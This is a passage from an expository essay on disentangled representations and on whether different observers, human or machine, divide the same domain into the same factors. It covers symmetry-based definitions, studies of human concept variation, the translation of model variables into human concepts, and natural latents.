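The mixing function can also provide the missing structure. *Mechanistic Independence* defines factors by how they act on the observations and makes no assumption that they are statistically independent. In the strictest version, each factor affects its own set of pixels. A looser version lets these sets overlap, as shadows and reflections do, but neither may contain the other. If no factor can be split further by the same test, a learned model that passes the test recovers the true factors, up to order and invertible changes within each one. (The looser version needs some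 further conditions.)

These two tests suit separate objects better than attributes of one object. Two discs that are far apart affect different pixels. But changing one disc's size affects the pixels at its rim, and changing its brightness affects all its pixels, including those at the rim, so its size and brightness fail both tests.

The paper gives further tests based on sparsity and on how factors interact, and says that there is "no universal notion" of independence for mechanisms. How the data arise determines whether a particular test holds, but the designer chooses which test defines a factor, at least where different tests would divide the data differently.

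### Symmetries

Physicists often describe a system by its symmetry transformations, which are changes that leave some property of the system the same. For example, moving an apple does not change which apple it is. These transformations form a group if they can be combined and undone. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts with such a group and a way of splitting it into independent subgroups. It defines a representation as disentangled with respect to that split if the representation divides into parts and each subgroup changes only its own part.

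Their main example is an object that moves around a grid and changes colour in steps around a circle of hues. When it leaves one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. The transformations can be split into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes, or just into moves and colour changes. A representation that mixes the two directions is entangled under the three-way split and disentangled under the two-way split. Higgins and colleagues see this as useful, since different tasks may call for different splits.

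Some splits are much stranger. If a row of the grid has as many cells as there are hues, one can replace "step right" and "next hue" with "step right" and "step right while moving to the next hue". Every combination of horizontal moves and colour changes still has exactly one description in these terms. The matching factors are the hue and the position minus the hue, which is the same kind of trick as grue and bleen. Splits can also be too fine. On a row of six cells, whether a cell's number is odd or even and its remainder after division by three together fix its position, and each could be a factor. (Higgins and colleagues use four cells as their example, but the group of moves around a row of four does not split.)

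Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world makes one split into factors natural, but they leave open how to find it. They suggest that acting in the world would help. For instance, gravity makes vertical moves different from horizontal ones. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

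The mathematics of symmetry rules out some factors that people would expect. For example, rotations around three axes can't be three separate factors, because turning an object 90 degrees around one axis and then 90 degrees around another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (Qiu, 2022) similarly proves that distinct continuous factors can serve together as coordinates, at least locally, exactly when the order in which one changes them makes no difference. Rotating a portrait around the centre of the image and shifting it sideways don't meet this condition, even if those two operations generated the whole data set. Many coordinate systems do meet it, and Qiu calls the choice among them "arbitrary" and leaves their meaning to the observer.

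### Which experiments an observer can do

*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of factors that depend on the observer. In this framework, an action is an experiment that reveals a system's properties without changing them. A representation is minimal if its coordinates can vary freely and each permitted experiment uses only as many of them as its outcome requires.

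Suppose a particle has mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, which depends only on m, and another measures the electric force on it in a fixed field, which depends only on q. If the observer can do either experiment alone or both together, every minimal representation separates mass from charge. The pair (m, m + q) contains the same information but is not minimal, because it takes both coordinates to predict the electric force, which is a single number.

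Now suppose the observer can measure the electric force only together with the gravitational force. The combined experiment needs two coordinates either way, so (m, m + q) works as well as (m, q). Mass still has its own coordinate because one experiment depends on mass alone, but the other coordinate can mix charge with mass.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues then trained a neural network on simulated paths of particles. In one experiment, the particle collides with a heavier object, and its path afterwards depends on its mass. In the other, it moves through an electric field, where its acceleration is proportional to its charge-to-mass ratio, q/m, so a particle with mass 1 and charge 2 follows the same path as one with mass 2 and charge 4.

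The network is a VAE with a second encoder, which takes the experiment as input and sets how much noise to add to each latent variable. Training favours adding noise to every variable that the experiment doesn't need. The researchers had expected the network to use both mass (m) and charge (q) to predict the path through the field. It learned m and q/m instead, because the ratio alone was enough to predict the path. These two experiments can't isolate charge, and the researchers conclude that doing so would require a better experiment.

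Adding a strong magnetic field that the observer could not control made both outcomes depend on both mass and charge. The network then learned two mixtures of these properties.

| Permitted experiments | What the outcomes depend on | Factors in a minimal representation |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force, electric force, or both | m; q; m and q | m and q |
| Gravitational force, or both forces together | m; m and q | m and any second coordinate that completes it, such as q or m + q |
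| Collision, or path through an electric field | m; q/m | m and q/m |
| The same two in a strong magnetic field | m and q in both cases | any two coordinates that together fix m and q |

The particles are the same in every row. Human physicists were in a similar position after J. J. Thomson's experiments of 1897, which gave only the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Measuring the charge itself took other kinds of experiment.

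A factor that looks odd to a person is therefore not necessarily a mistake. An observer limited to the collision and the electric field can predict everything it will ever see from m and q/m, so it has no use for charge as a separate variable. Someone with other instruments does need charge, and can calculate it by multiplying m by q/m. Translation is easy here because both descriptions contain the same information.

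The approach separates factors only as far as the experiments do. In a test with four hidden factors, one experiment depended on the first two and another on the last three. The network learned a coordinate that encoded almost nothing but the shared factor, as the theory predicts, but it left others mixed.

The researchers also simulated pairs of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Describing the state of a pair takes 15 numbers. When the network had to predict the results of 15 standard measurements, it learned one coordinate for each. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues note that a different set of measurements would lead to "a completely different representation" of the same states.

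## Do people divide the same domain in the same way?

The simulated observers of Muñoz-Gil and colleagues learned different factors because they could do different experiments. People differ in experience, training and purpose, and they disagree about even common animals, although one might expect them to learn the same factors because they have much the same senses and ways of acting on the world.

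### Variants of "penguin"

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half of whom judged animals and half politicians. Each person got one target, such as "penguin", and answered 36 questions like "which is more similar to a penguin, a chicken or a whale?", one for each pair of the nine other animals on the list. Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not just guessing.

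The researchers then grouped people by their answers. Their statistical model keeps the number of groups small but adds one when answers differ by more than inconsistency would explain. Two people with the same concept should disagree on about 12% of the questions, or four of the 36, through inconsistency alone. With up to 100 people per word, the researchers found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 for each politician.

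A sample of this size would miss rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not seen. The simplest form adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of variants found in only one person and f₂ is the number found in exactly two. If a sample had ten variants, with f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 2, the estimate would be 14. Using a refined version, the researchers concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

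Having many variants would matter little if nearly everyone shared the same one. Marti and colleagues estimate that two random people have the same variant with a probability of about 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the senior researcher, put the figure for penguins at "around 12 percent", which is about what eight equally common variants would give. A probability of 70%, the top of the range for the animals, requires at least 70% of people to share a single variant.

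Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true share was near zero or near 80%.

The paper reports that average agreement between people is 50%, with a range of 33% to 62% across concepts. This range is hard to interpret. When a large group answers a question with two options, about half of all pairs agree even if opinion is evenly split, so ordinary agreement can't be as low as 33%.

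In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of variants was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that some people may simply have understood "graceful" differently.

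People can disagree about a thing's features and still use the same factors. Kidd suggests that people who have watched penguins waddle may think penguins are heavy, while people who know that birds have light skeletons may think penguins are light. Both groups have a variable for weight but give the penguin different values of it.

The similarity answers are also ambiguous because people who use the same dimensions can weight them differently. If a person's 36 answers are consistent, they rank the other nine animals by similarity to a penguin. Suppose two people both compare animals by ancestry and habitat, but one gives habitat more weight. That person may rank seals and whales above eagles, and the other may do the reverse. The model could then put them in different groups. Marti and colleagues point out that they grouped patterns of answers and did not model the dimensions behind them.

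Differences in how people weight dimensions can help identify the dimensions they share. In 1970, J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method that assumes people share a set of dimensions but weight them differently. One person's similarity judgements fit equally well however the axes are rotated. If the weights vary enough between people, the method can determine the axes, much as the difference between the two factories did for the discs.

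### Drawings from 236 countries and territories

*Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.6 billion drawings from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw one of 344 things, such as a pizza or a crow, while a neural network tries to recognise it. To find typical forms, the researchers took up to 10,000 drawings of each thing from each of 100 countries, used an image model to measure how alike the drawings were, and looked for clusters.

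The median number of clusters was two. Doughnuts had one, pizzas had two (a slice and a whole pizza), and crows had 21. Countries also differed in how often people drew each form, and those with similar habits fell into regional groups, such as South America and post-Soviet Eurasia. Similarities in drawing habits matched cultural distances from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, 32% more closely than similarities based on translated words did.

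This is good evidence that typical images vary between cultures, but weak evidence that concepts do. Someone who draws a slice of pizza presumably knows about whole pizzas too, and the two clusters for fish differ only in whether the fish faces left or right. The sample is also limited, since about 41% of the drawings came from the United States and the data include only drawings that the game's network recognised, which probably removed many unusual ones.

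Another result from the study is more relevant to dimensions. For each concept, the researchers ranked the other concepts by similarity, once using the drawings and once using a language model's representations of the words. The two rankings barely agreed, averaging about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest match to a slice of pizza by shape was a triangle, and a whole pizza came 284th. The same person can recognise both kinds of similarity, and so may divide the same things in more than one way.

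### Experts who sort the same things

When people sort items into groups, they produce a partition, so sorting tasks give more direct evidence of how they factor a domain than feature judgements do. However, the result may be only the first partition that came to mind.

*Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes an experiment that Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran published in 1997. They studied 24 tree experts from the Chicago area, of whom five were taxonomists, nine were landscapers and ten maintained trees in parks. They gave the experts cards with the names of 48 trees and asked them to group the trees that "go together by nature". The experts then merged their groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones.

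Most groups of trees across the sample followed botanical family or appearance. But the landscapers also made groups such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers often had a group for "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of care. The taxonomists made no groups based on practical goals.

These experts also reasoned differently about the same trees. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) told them about two new diseases, one affecting two similar trees and the other two dissimilar trees, and asked which would probably affect more other kinds of tree. Taxonomists chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and maintenance workers 27%. In one question, where the similar pair was two birches, maintenance workers often argued that birches are widely planted and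 catch diseases easily, so a disease of birches would have more chances to spread.

The Itzaj Maya of Guatemala gave similar ecological reasons when asked such questions about mammals. They chose the more varied pair 35% of the time, compared with 96% for University of Michigan students. The maintenance workers answered more like the Itzaj than like the taxonomists in their own city.

Training can affect how people divide a domain even when the instruction states a purpose. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, and both repeated their sorts almost exactly when they sorted the problems again.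 But the groups shared only five of the 20 distinct categories. Undergraduates grouped problems by the kinds of objects involved, such as blocks on inclined planes, while PhD students grouped them by the physical law that would solve them.

For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 problems that roughly crossed these two factors, so that problems about the same object could require different laws. One novice sorted entirely by objects and surface wording, and labelled two momentum problems "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy. A physics professor sorted by law, with one exception. A fourth-year undergraduate used both factors, separating problems about forces according to the objects in them. These are individual cases, but they show people with different training sorting the same problems by different factors.

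The contrast between novices and experts may be less sharp than these small groups suggest. Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each (*Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*). In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, they report that their findings contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

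### Colour words

Basic colour words divide a continuous range of colours into groups, and the boundaries differ between languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while many languages have a single word for green and blue. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in *Basic Color Terms* (1969) that the categories these words name nevertheless come from a small shared set, and that languages add them in a largely fixed order. For example, a language with only three basic colour words typically has one for red.

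The World Color Survey later tested this idea on speakers of 110 unwritten languages, who named each of 330 coloured chips. In 2003, Kay and Terry Regier located the centre of each colour category in a standard colour space and measured how closely the centres from different languages clustered. To see how much clustering chance would produce, they rotated each language's categories around the colour circle by a random amount. In a thousand such simulations, the centres never clustered as tightly as the real ones.

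A larger colour vocabulary lets a listener identify a colour more precisely but takes more information to use. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues found that most of the surveyed languages come close to the best possible trade-off between the two. If they are right, much of the difference between languages is in how finely they divide the colours.

Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown reported in 2009 that even speakers of the same language often use different naming schemes, and that a few schemes recur throughout the survey.

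Colour naming is evidence of how people group colours, but not of whether they separate hue from brightness, since a word such as "pink" or "brown" depends on both. Colour may also be an unusually regular domain. Pera and colleagues note that large studies of texts find similar concepts of colour, kinship and natural objects across languages, but marked differences in concepts of emotions, body parts and food.

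### Shared ranks of plants and animals

*Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, by Atran, Medin and Ross, reports that all societies appear to classify animals and plants in similar ways. People everywhere seem to arrange living things in ranks, from broad groups such as tree and fish, to narrower ones such as oak and trout, to particular kinds of oak or trout. Anthropologists call the oak and trout level the folk-generic rank.

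Coley and colleagues tested whether people treat one taxonomic rank as special when they make inferences. For example, they told Northwestern University students that all trout have a certain enzyme and asked how likely it was that all fish have it. They asked Itzaj Maya adults similar questions about diseases of local species. Both groups' confidence fell most sharply when the conclusion went beyond the folk-generic rank, from trout to all fish or from oaks to all trees.

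The researchers had expected this of the Itzaj, who know the forest well, but not of the students. Earlier experiments by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that Berkeley students knew many features of trees in general but few additional ones of oaks or maples. Coley and colleagues suggest that the students learned from language to treat this rank as special, since names such as "red oak" and "northern red oak" mark oak as the main unit. If that is right, the agreement may come partly from how people name species. Atran, Estin and colleagues conclude that the differences between Americans and Maya are "clearly a second-order effect" compared with the special status of this rank in both cultures.

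These ranks are not factors, however, because they are nested, like the broad and narrow topics in Steerling-8B's library.

Agreement about groups also doesn't show that people use the same dimensions. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues give the example of ticks, which distinguish mammals from other animals almost as people do but detect them by the smell of butyric acid. Similarly, American students and Itzaj Maya both sorted mammals into groups that matched scientific classification fairly well, but the students relied heavily on size, while the Itzaj used a wider range of physical and ecological features. Different criteria can produce much the same groups because the properties of living things are correlated.

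### Learning a word from a few examples

Children could hardly learn words as quickly as they do unless they shared many of adults' preferences about how to group objects. A set of 16 objects has 65,536 subsets, and a new word could in principle name any of them. After a child hears the word applied to three of the objects, 8,192 subsets are still possible.

In experiments published in 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how children choose among the possible meanings of a new word. Children of about four who heard a made-up word for one Dalmatian sometimes applied it to dogs of other breeds, but those who heard it for three Dalmatians rarely did. This makes sense if the children treated the examples as a random sample of the things the word names. If one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian, three dogs picked at random will all be Dalmatians only once in 8,000 tries, so the word probably doesn't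 mean "dog". But this reasoning works only for a child who already considers "dogs" and "Dalmatians" more plausible meanings than thousands of odd collections.

Even very young children have expectations when they hear a new word. Coley and colleagues cite evidence that two-year-olds expect members of a category to share hidden properties even when the members look different.

A few examples can be enough for people to agree on a category's typical members but not on its borderline cases. In 1973 the linguist William Labov found that people agreed about which vessels were cups and which were bowls when the shapes were extreme, but disagreed about the ones in between. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, asked 104 people about borderline cases, such as whether dusk is day or night and whether the top surface in an upside-down house is a ceiling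 or a floor. They found about five variants of meaning per word, for both everyday nouns and political terms. They had chosen cases likely to divide opinion, so this estimate is meant to be close to the maximum variation for each word.

### Matching experience and fixing the task

The clearest evidence on how much variation remains comes from Medin and colleagues' study of fishing experts in Wisconsin. Half were Menominee, a Native American people, and half were European Americans from a neighbouring county. The two groups were similar in age, education and their decades of experience, and they fished for largely the same species with the same methods. The Menominee cared more about fishing for food, and the European Americans more about fishing for sport.

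In the first experiment, 16 experts from each group sorted 44 kinds of fish by which ones "go together by nature". The researchers avoided asking about similarity because, in their earlier work, people other than students tended to reply "similar in what respects?" and then sorted differently from one another. Marti and colleagues' similarity questions may have the same problem, since they also left the basis of comparison open.

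The Menominee and European American experts shared much of their classification of fish, and one common pattern accounted for 57% of the variation in how they sorted. But they gave different reasons for their sorting, with the Menominee more often citing ecology, such as whether a fish lives in rivers or lakes, and the European Americans more often citing taxonomy or appearance.

The researchers looked for dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which makes a map that places fish close together if people often sorted them together. A map with two dimensions captured 96% of the variation in the European American sorts. The map of the Menominee sorts needed three dimensions to reach 94%, and one of them correlated strongly (0.72) with habitat. Both maps also had a dimension related to size, although nobody had mentioned size as a reason for their sorting. Medin and colleagues think it appeared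 because size correlates with other distinctions, such as that between baitfish and game fish. So a dimension that fits people's sorts may not be a variable they use when thinking about fish.

The difference in the use of habitat could mean that the European Americans lacked the relevant knowledge or that they had it and didn't use it. To find out which, the researchers asked 14 experts from each group to sort the fish by shared habitat. This time one pattern accounted for 72% of the variation, and the groups did not detectably differ.

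In another experiment, researchers asked Menominee and European American participants how each species affects others. When the questions came quickly, the Menominee reported more relations, including cases where two species affect each other. European Americans tended to mention only adult fish eating other fish. About a year later, the researchers asked about 34 of the same pairs at a slower pace, and most of the difference between the groups disappeared.

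| | Menominee experts | European American experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for groups: taxonomy or appearance | 33% | 62% |
| Reasons for groups: practical goals | 27% | 32% |
| Reasons for groups: ecology | 40% | 6% |
| Average relations reported for the 34 pairs, fast pace | 28.3 | 17.3 |
| Average relations reported for the 34 pairs, slower pace | 32.6 | 29.3 |

The researchers had not planned the comparison of speeds, and some participants had already answered the same questions the year before. With 14 people in each group, they could also have missed a modest difference. Still, together with the habitat experiment, the comparison suggests that the groups differed mainly in which knowledge came to mind first. Experts in other fields can change perspective too. *From deep to superficial categorization with increasing expertise* compares how teachers and designers sorted mathematical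 material, and describes the ability to shift perspectives on a domain as part of expertise.

Stating the task may therefore remove much of the variation between people with comparable training, at least for familiar animals. It does not make up for missing training, since Chi and colleagues' undergraduates sorted by objects even though they were told to sort by method of solution. Some individual variation also remains. In the habitat experiment, the common pattern left 28% of the variation unexplained, which includes both personal differences and noise. Fish are probably a favourable case, because their properties tend to occur together and the experts had decades to observe them.

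## When can one observer's concepts be translated into another's?

The European American fishing experts rarely mentioned habitat when they sorted fish, but they could sort by it when the researchers asked. Differences in how observers divide a domain matter less if each can work out the other's divisions. Likewise, if people could reliably translate a model's variables into their own, a designer would have less reason to make the model compute with human variables.

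### Attaching names to a machine's variables

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes three sets of variables. The first is the world's generative factors, which produce an observation such as a photograph. The second is a machine's representation of the photograph, and the third is the person's own concepts used to describe it.

A person's concepts need not match the generative factors. Colour-blind people can't tell apart some wavelengths that helped produce an image. The biological processes that ripen an apple affect how it looks, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by its redness. A doctor may need an explanation that includes the word "intraepithelial", which would only confuse a patient. A machine could therefore recover the true factors and still be unreadable to a particular person. Marconato and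 colleagues count this as a drawback of GlanceNets, an earlier type of model that Marconato helped develop, because they are trained to match the generative factors instead of anyone's vocabulary.

They describe translation as a game of transferring names. In this game, a person has a panel of knobs, one for each of their concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the colour knob, sees which variable changes, and labels it "colour". In practice, researchers do something similar by showing the machine examples that people have already labelled.

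The game works if each machine variable m that the person needs to read has the form m = μ(h, noise), where h is one of the person's concepts, and two conditions hold:

1. No mixing: as long as h stays the same, m does not respond to changes in anything else.
2. Monotonicity: as h increases, the average value of m always rises or always falls.

Several machine variables may track the same concept. For example, one may store a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. A person can give both the same name.

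Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is an extra requirement, and without it even a perfectly disentangled representation can be unreadable. For example, a machine could store a disc's radius, a whole number of millimetres between 10 and 99, with its digits reversed.

| What the machine stores | No mixing | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Radius; brightness | yes | yes |
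| Area; brightness | yes | yes |
| Radius plus brightness; radius minus brightness | no | does not apply |
| Radius with its digits reversed; brightness | yes | no |

In the last row, one variable carries all the information about the radius and nothing else. But as the person turns the radius knob from 19 to 20 to 21, the display changes from 91 to 2 to 12. The person can tell that the variable depends on the radius, but can't predict its next value. A machine that stored only whether the radius was odd or even would be worse, because the person couldn't recover the radius even with a complete table of values.

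Smoothness rules out scrambling of this kind. A continuous function of one variable that never takes the same value twice must always rise or always fall. Some theorems covered earlier, such as the one about pairs that share some factors, assume smooth and invertible mixing, so they allow each factor to be rescaled only monotonically. Scrambling is more of a danger for counts and categories, which have no values in between.

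### Concepts that belong together or affect each other

A machine may also spread one concept over several variables. It could store hue as the sine and cosine of an angle around the colour circle. Each number depends only on hue, but each rises and falls as the hue moves around the circle, so neither is monotonic. Marconato and colleagues therefore also define a looser condition in which the person transfers names to whole blocks of variables. The machine may mix variables within a block, for example by storing an object's position as distance and angle, but not across blocks.

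The mixing must be reversible, and the person must be able to predict its effects. Rotating and rescaling the coordinates of a position would probably be acceptable. A conformal map, which preserves angles but can greatly distort sizes, is also reversible, but people may not be able to follow it. Nose shape and sky colour would make a bad block because changing one could alter numbers that the person associates with the other. The researchers regard this compatibility as psychological and suggest testing it with user studies. For example, whether the rotated size and brightness of a disc are readable depends on whether people can think of size and brightness as a pair, which mathematics alone can't settle.

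Concepts that affect each other raise a further problem. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob should change both the machine's temperature variable and its colour variable. This can happen even if the machine has no internal link between the two, because the machine sees the metal's new colour. But without that link, if the person raises the temperature variable directly, the colour variable will not change. The variables are named correctly, but the edit does not have the effect the person expects. To rule this out, the machine's causal model must also match the person's, so that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. Researchers call this relation a causal abstraction.

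### The cost of a translation

Translation takes far less data when each concept already matches one machine variable. Suppose a person has 20 yes-or-no concepts. If each has a matching variable, about 20 examples are enough to find every match, because each concept only has to be changed once. If the machine's variables instead combine the concepts in an arbitrary reversible way, no information is lost, but Marconato and colleagues estimate that the translation might take up to 2²⁰ examples, about a million.

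They don't require a perfect match, and cite Marti and colleagues' study of animal concepts as evidence that people can communicate without fully agreeing on what words mean. The match may also need to cover only the concepts and values that come up. For example, someone reading explanations from a machine that sorts apples by ripeness needs its "red" to mean red, but doesn't need its "blue" to mean blue. Even a perfect match may not be enough, because people can misread an explanation if they are inattentive or it contains too much information.

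In one example from *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025), a model receives two features of an object and outputs a 0 or a 1. A person translates the features as "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the output as "is it even?". The person can translate the model's output, or translate the features and work out the answer themselves. The paper counts the model as interpretable to that person if both ways give the same answer for every input.

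By this definition, every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user, so showing that a translation exists proves little. Checking a translation is also hard, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible images of just 100 black or white pixels. Barbiero and colleagues reduce the work by checking a small set of concepts instead of pixels, provided that the concepts keep the information the task needs and have a sound translation. A translation is sound if the translated word applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "red" in Latin is "rubrum", and "unum" means "one". If the only red things anyone had examined were red 1s, both Latin words would pass as translations of "red", and a red object of another kind would be needed to expose the mistake.

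### Natural latents

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a more general version of this problem famous. Two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. The two models of the discs are an example, since one uses size and brightness and the other uses rotated factors. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer can guarantee that a latent variable can be translated into another observer's terms, whatever variables that observer uses.

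They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two properties of a latent variable matter:

- It *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known. It then explains everything that one observation reveals about the other.
- It is *redundant* if X₁ alone is enough to work out its value, and so is X₂ alone.

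A natural latent has both properties. The main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas are far apart and each contains very many particles, either one gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because the particles move chaotically, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the other once the temperature is known, so temperature also approximately mediates between them.

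The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. For example, suppose Bob explains the link between the chunks of gas with an unfamiliar mediator B. If knowing B left the gas equally likely to be hot or cold, then half the time one chunk would be hot and the other cold, because the chunks are independent given B. But the two chunks always have the same temperature, so B must determine it.

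The theorem on translation is that, if Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, looking at it again reveals nothing more about X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

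The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's variable might record the energy of every particle in the first chunk, and those energies determine the temperature but can't be recovered from it. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, it and the temperature can each be computed from the other.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real cases are usually approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

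The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips show the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is very uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time and leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty.

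The approximate version of the first theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Here the mediator (the bias) and the redundant variable (the median) are different. The median is not a natural latent, since coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 would both almost certainly give a majority of heads but produce quite different batches.

The bias comes closer to being one, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. But *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that the fit is never perfect, however many flips there are. A second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. That half bit matters less as the batches grow, because by the standard approximation 1,000 flips give about 4.4 bits and a million give about 9.4. Rounding the bias would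 make it easier to estimate from one batch, but the rounded value would explain slightly less of what the batches have in common.

### When no natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two observations may have no natural latent, even approximately. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) uses older results from information theory to show that slight noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. Suppose Alice sees a fair random bit and Bob sees a copy of it. The bit is an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces Bob's copy 1% of the time, the two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but nothing informative remains that both observers can work out with certainty, so no exact natural latent exists.

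The same is true of two normally distributed observations with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how close a latent variable can come in this case. If the latent must mediate exactly, at least one observer is missing at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of it until they see the other's observation. With a correlation of 0.8, the observations share 0.74 bits and the shortfall is 0.42 bits. Allowing the latent to leave 0.05 bits of the dependence unexplained reduces the shortfall to 0.26 bits.

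The shortfall grows towards half a bit as the two observations become more alike, but vanishes only when they are identical. The post's example is two cameras in opposite corners of a room. Two observers with slightly different views never have exactly the same concept of what is in the room, although the difference may be too small to matter.

### Agreeing on predictions and on parts

The theorems hold even when latent variables are only approximately natural, but they assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by the same two researchers, gives an example in which a small difference in predictions leads to completely different latents. A channel receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that its output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each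 gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is roughly the evidence that 50 heads in a row provide for a coin being two-headed. But Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the output to be independent of the input.

One could reply that Alice and Bob do not agree in any ordinary sense, so their concepts can reasonably differ. A commenter on the post also suggests that a realistic observer would form separate concepts for each hypothesis instead of one set for the mixture. The researchers partly repair the problem by constructing the latent variables so that the two observers roughly agree on what each value implies about the data. Their general bound for this method gets weaker as the number of observed variables grows.

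Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Temperature is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are two distant chunks of gas. But if X₁ is the positions of all the gas particles and X₂ is their velocities, then in an ideal gas X₁ reveals nothing about the temperature, so temperature is not redundant and not a natural latent. The theorem therefore assumes that both observers already share a split. *Condensation and Relevance* describes this as the general strategy of such theories, which assume agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive from it agreement on more abstract concepts.

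These assumptions are reasonable for two people looking at the same room. They are less likely to hold for a person and a language model, because the person learns from the senses and the model learns mostly from text.

### Shared information without shared coordinates

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee covers only the information in a natural latent, not its form. Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents for the same observations are isomorphic, meaning that each is a function of the other. Any reversible relabelling of a natural latent is also a natural latent. For example, if temperature is a natural latent, then temperature with its digits reversed is one too, because it explains the same dependence between the chunks of observations and can still be determined from either chunk.

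This matters more when the latent variable has several parts. Suppose Alice and Bob have two slightly noisy photographs of the same disc, and each photograph alone shows its size and brightness almost exactly. Size and brightness together are approximately a natural latent, and so are the two rotated factors together. The theorem guarantees that an observer who uses one pair can calculate the other, but it gives no reason to expect both observers to use the same pair. A machine could satisfy the theorem perfectly and still fail both of Marconato and colleagues' conditions. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and say observers must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

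*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains that condensation, a later theory by Sam Eisenstat, sorts latent variables by which observations they contribute to and treats natural latents as a special case. The post's example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups of two. A cluster's centre affects only the points in that cluster, a group's centre affects the points in both of its clusters, and the shape of the clusters affects all 36 points, so each gets its own variable.

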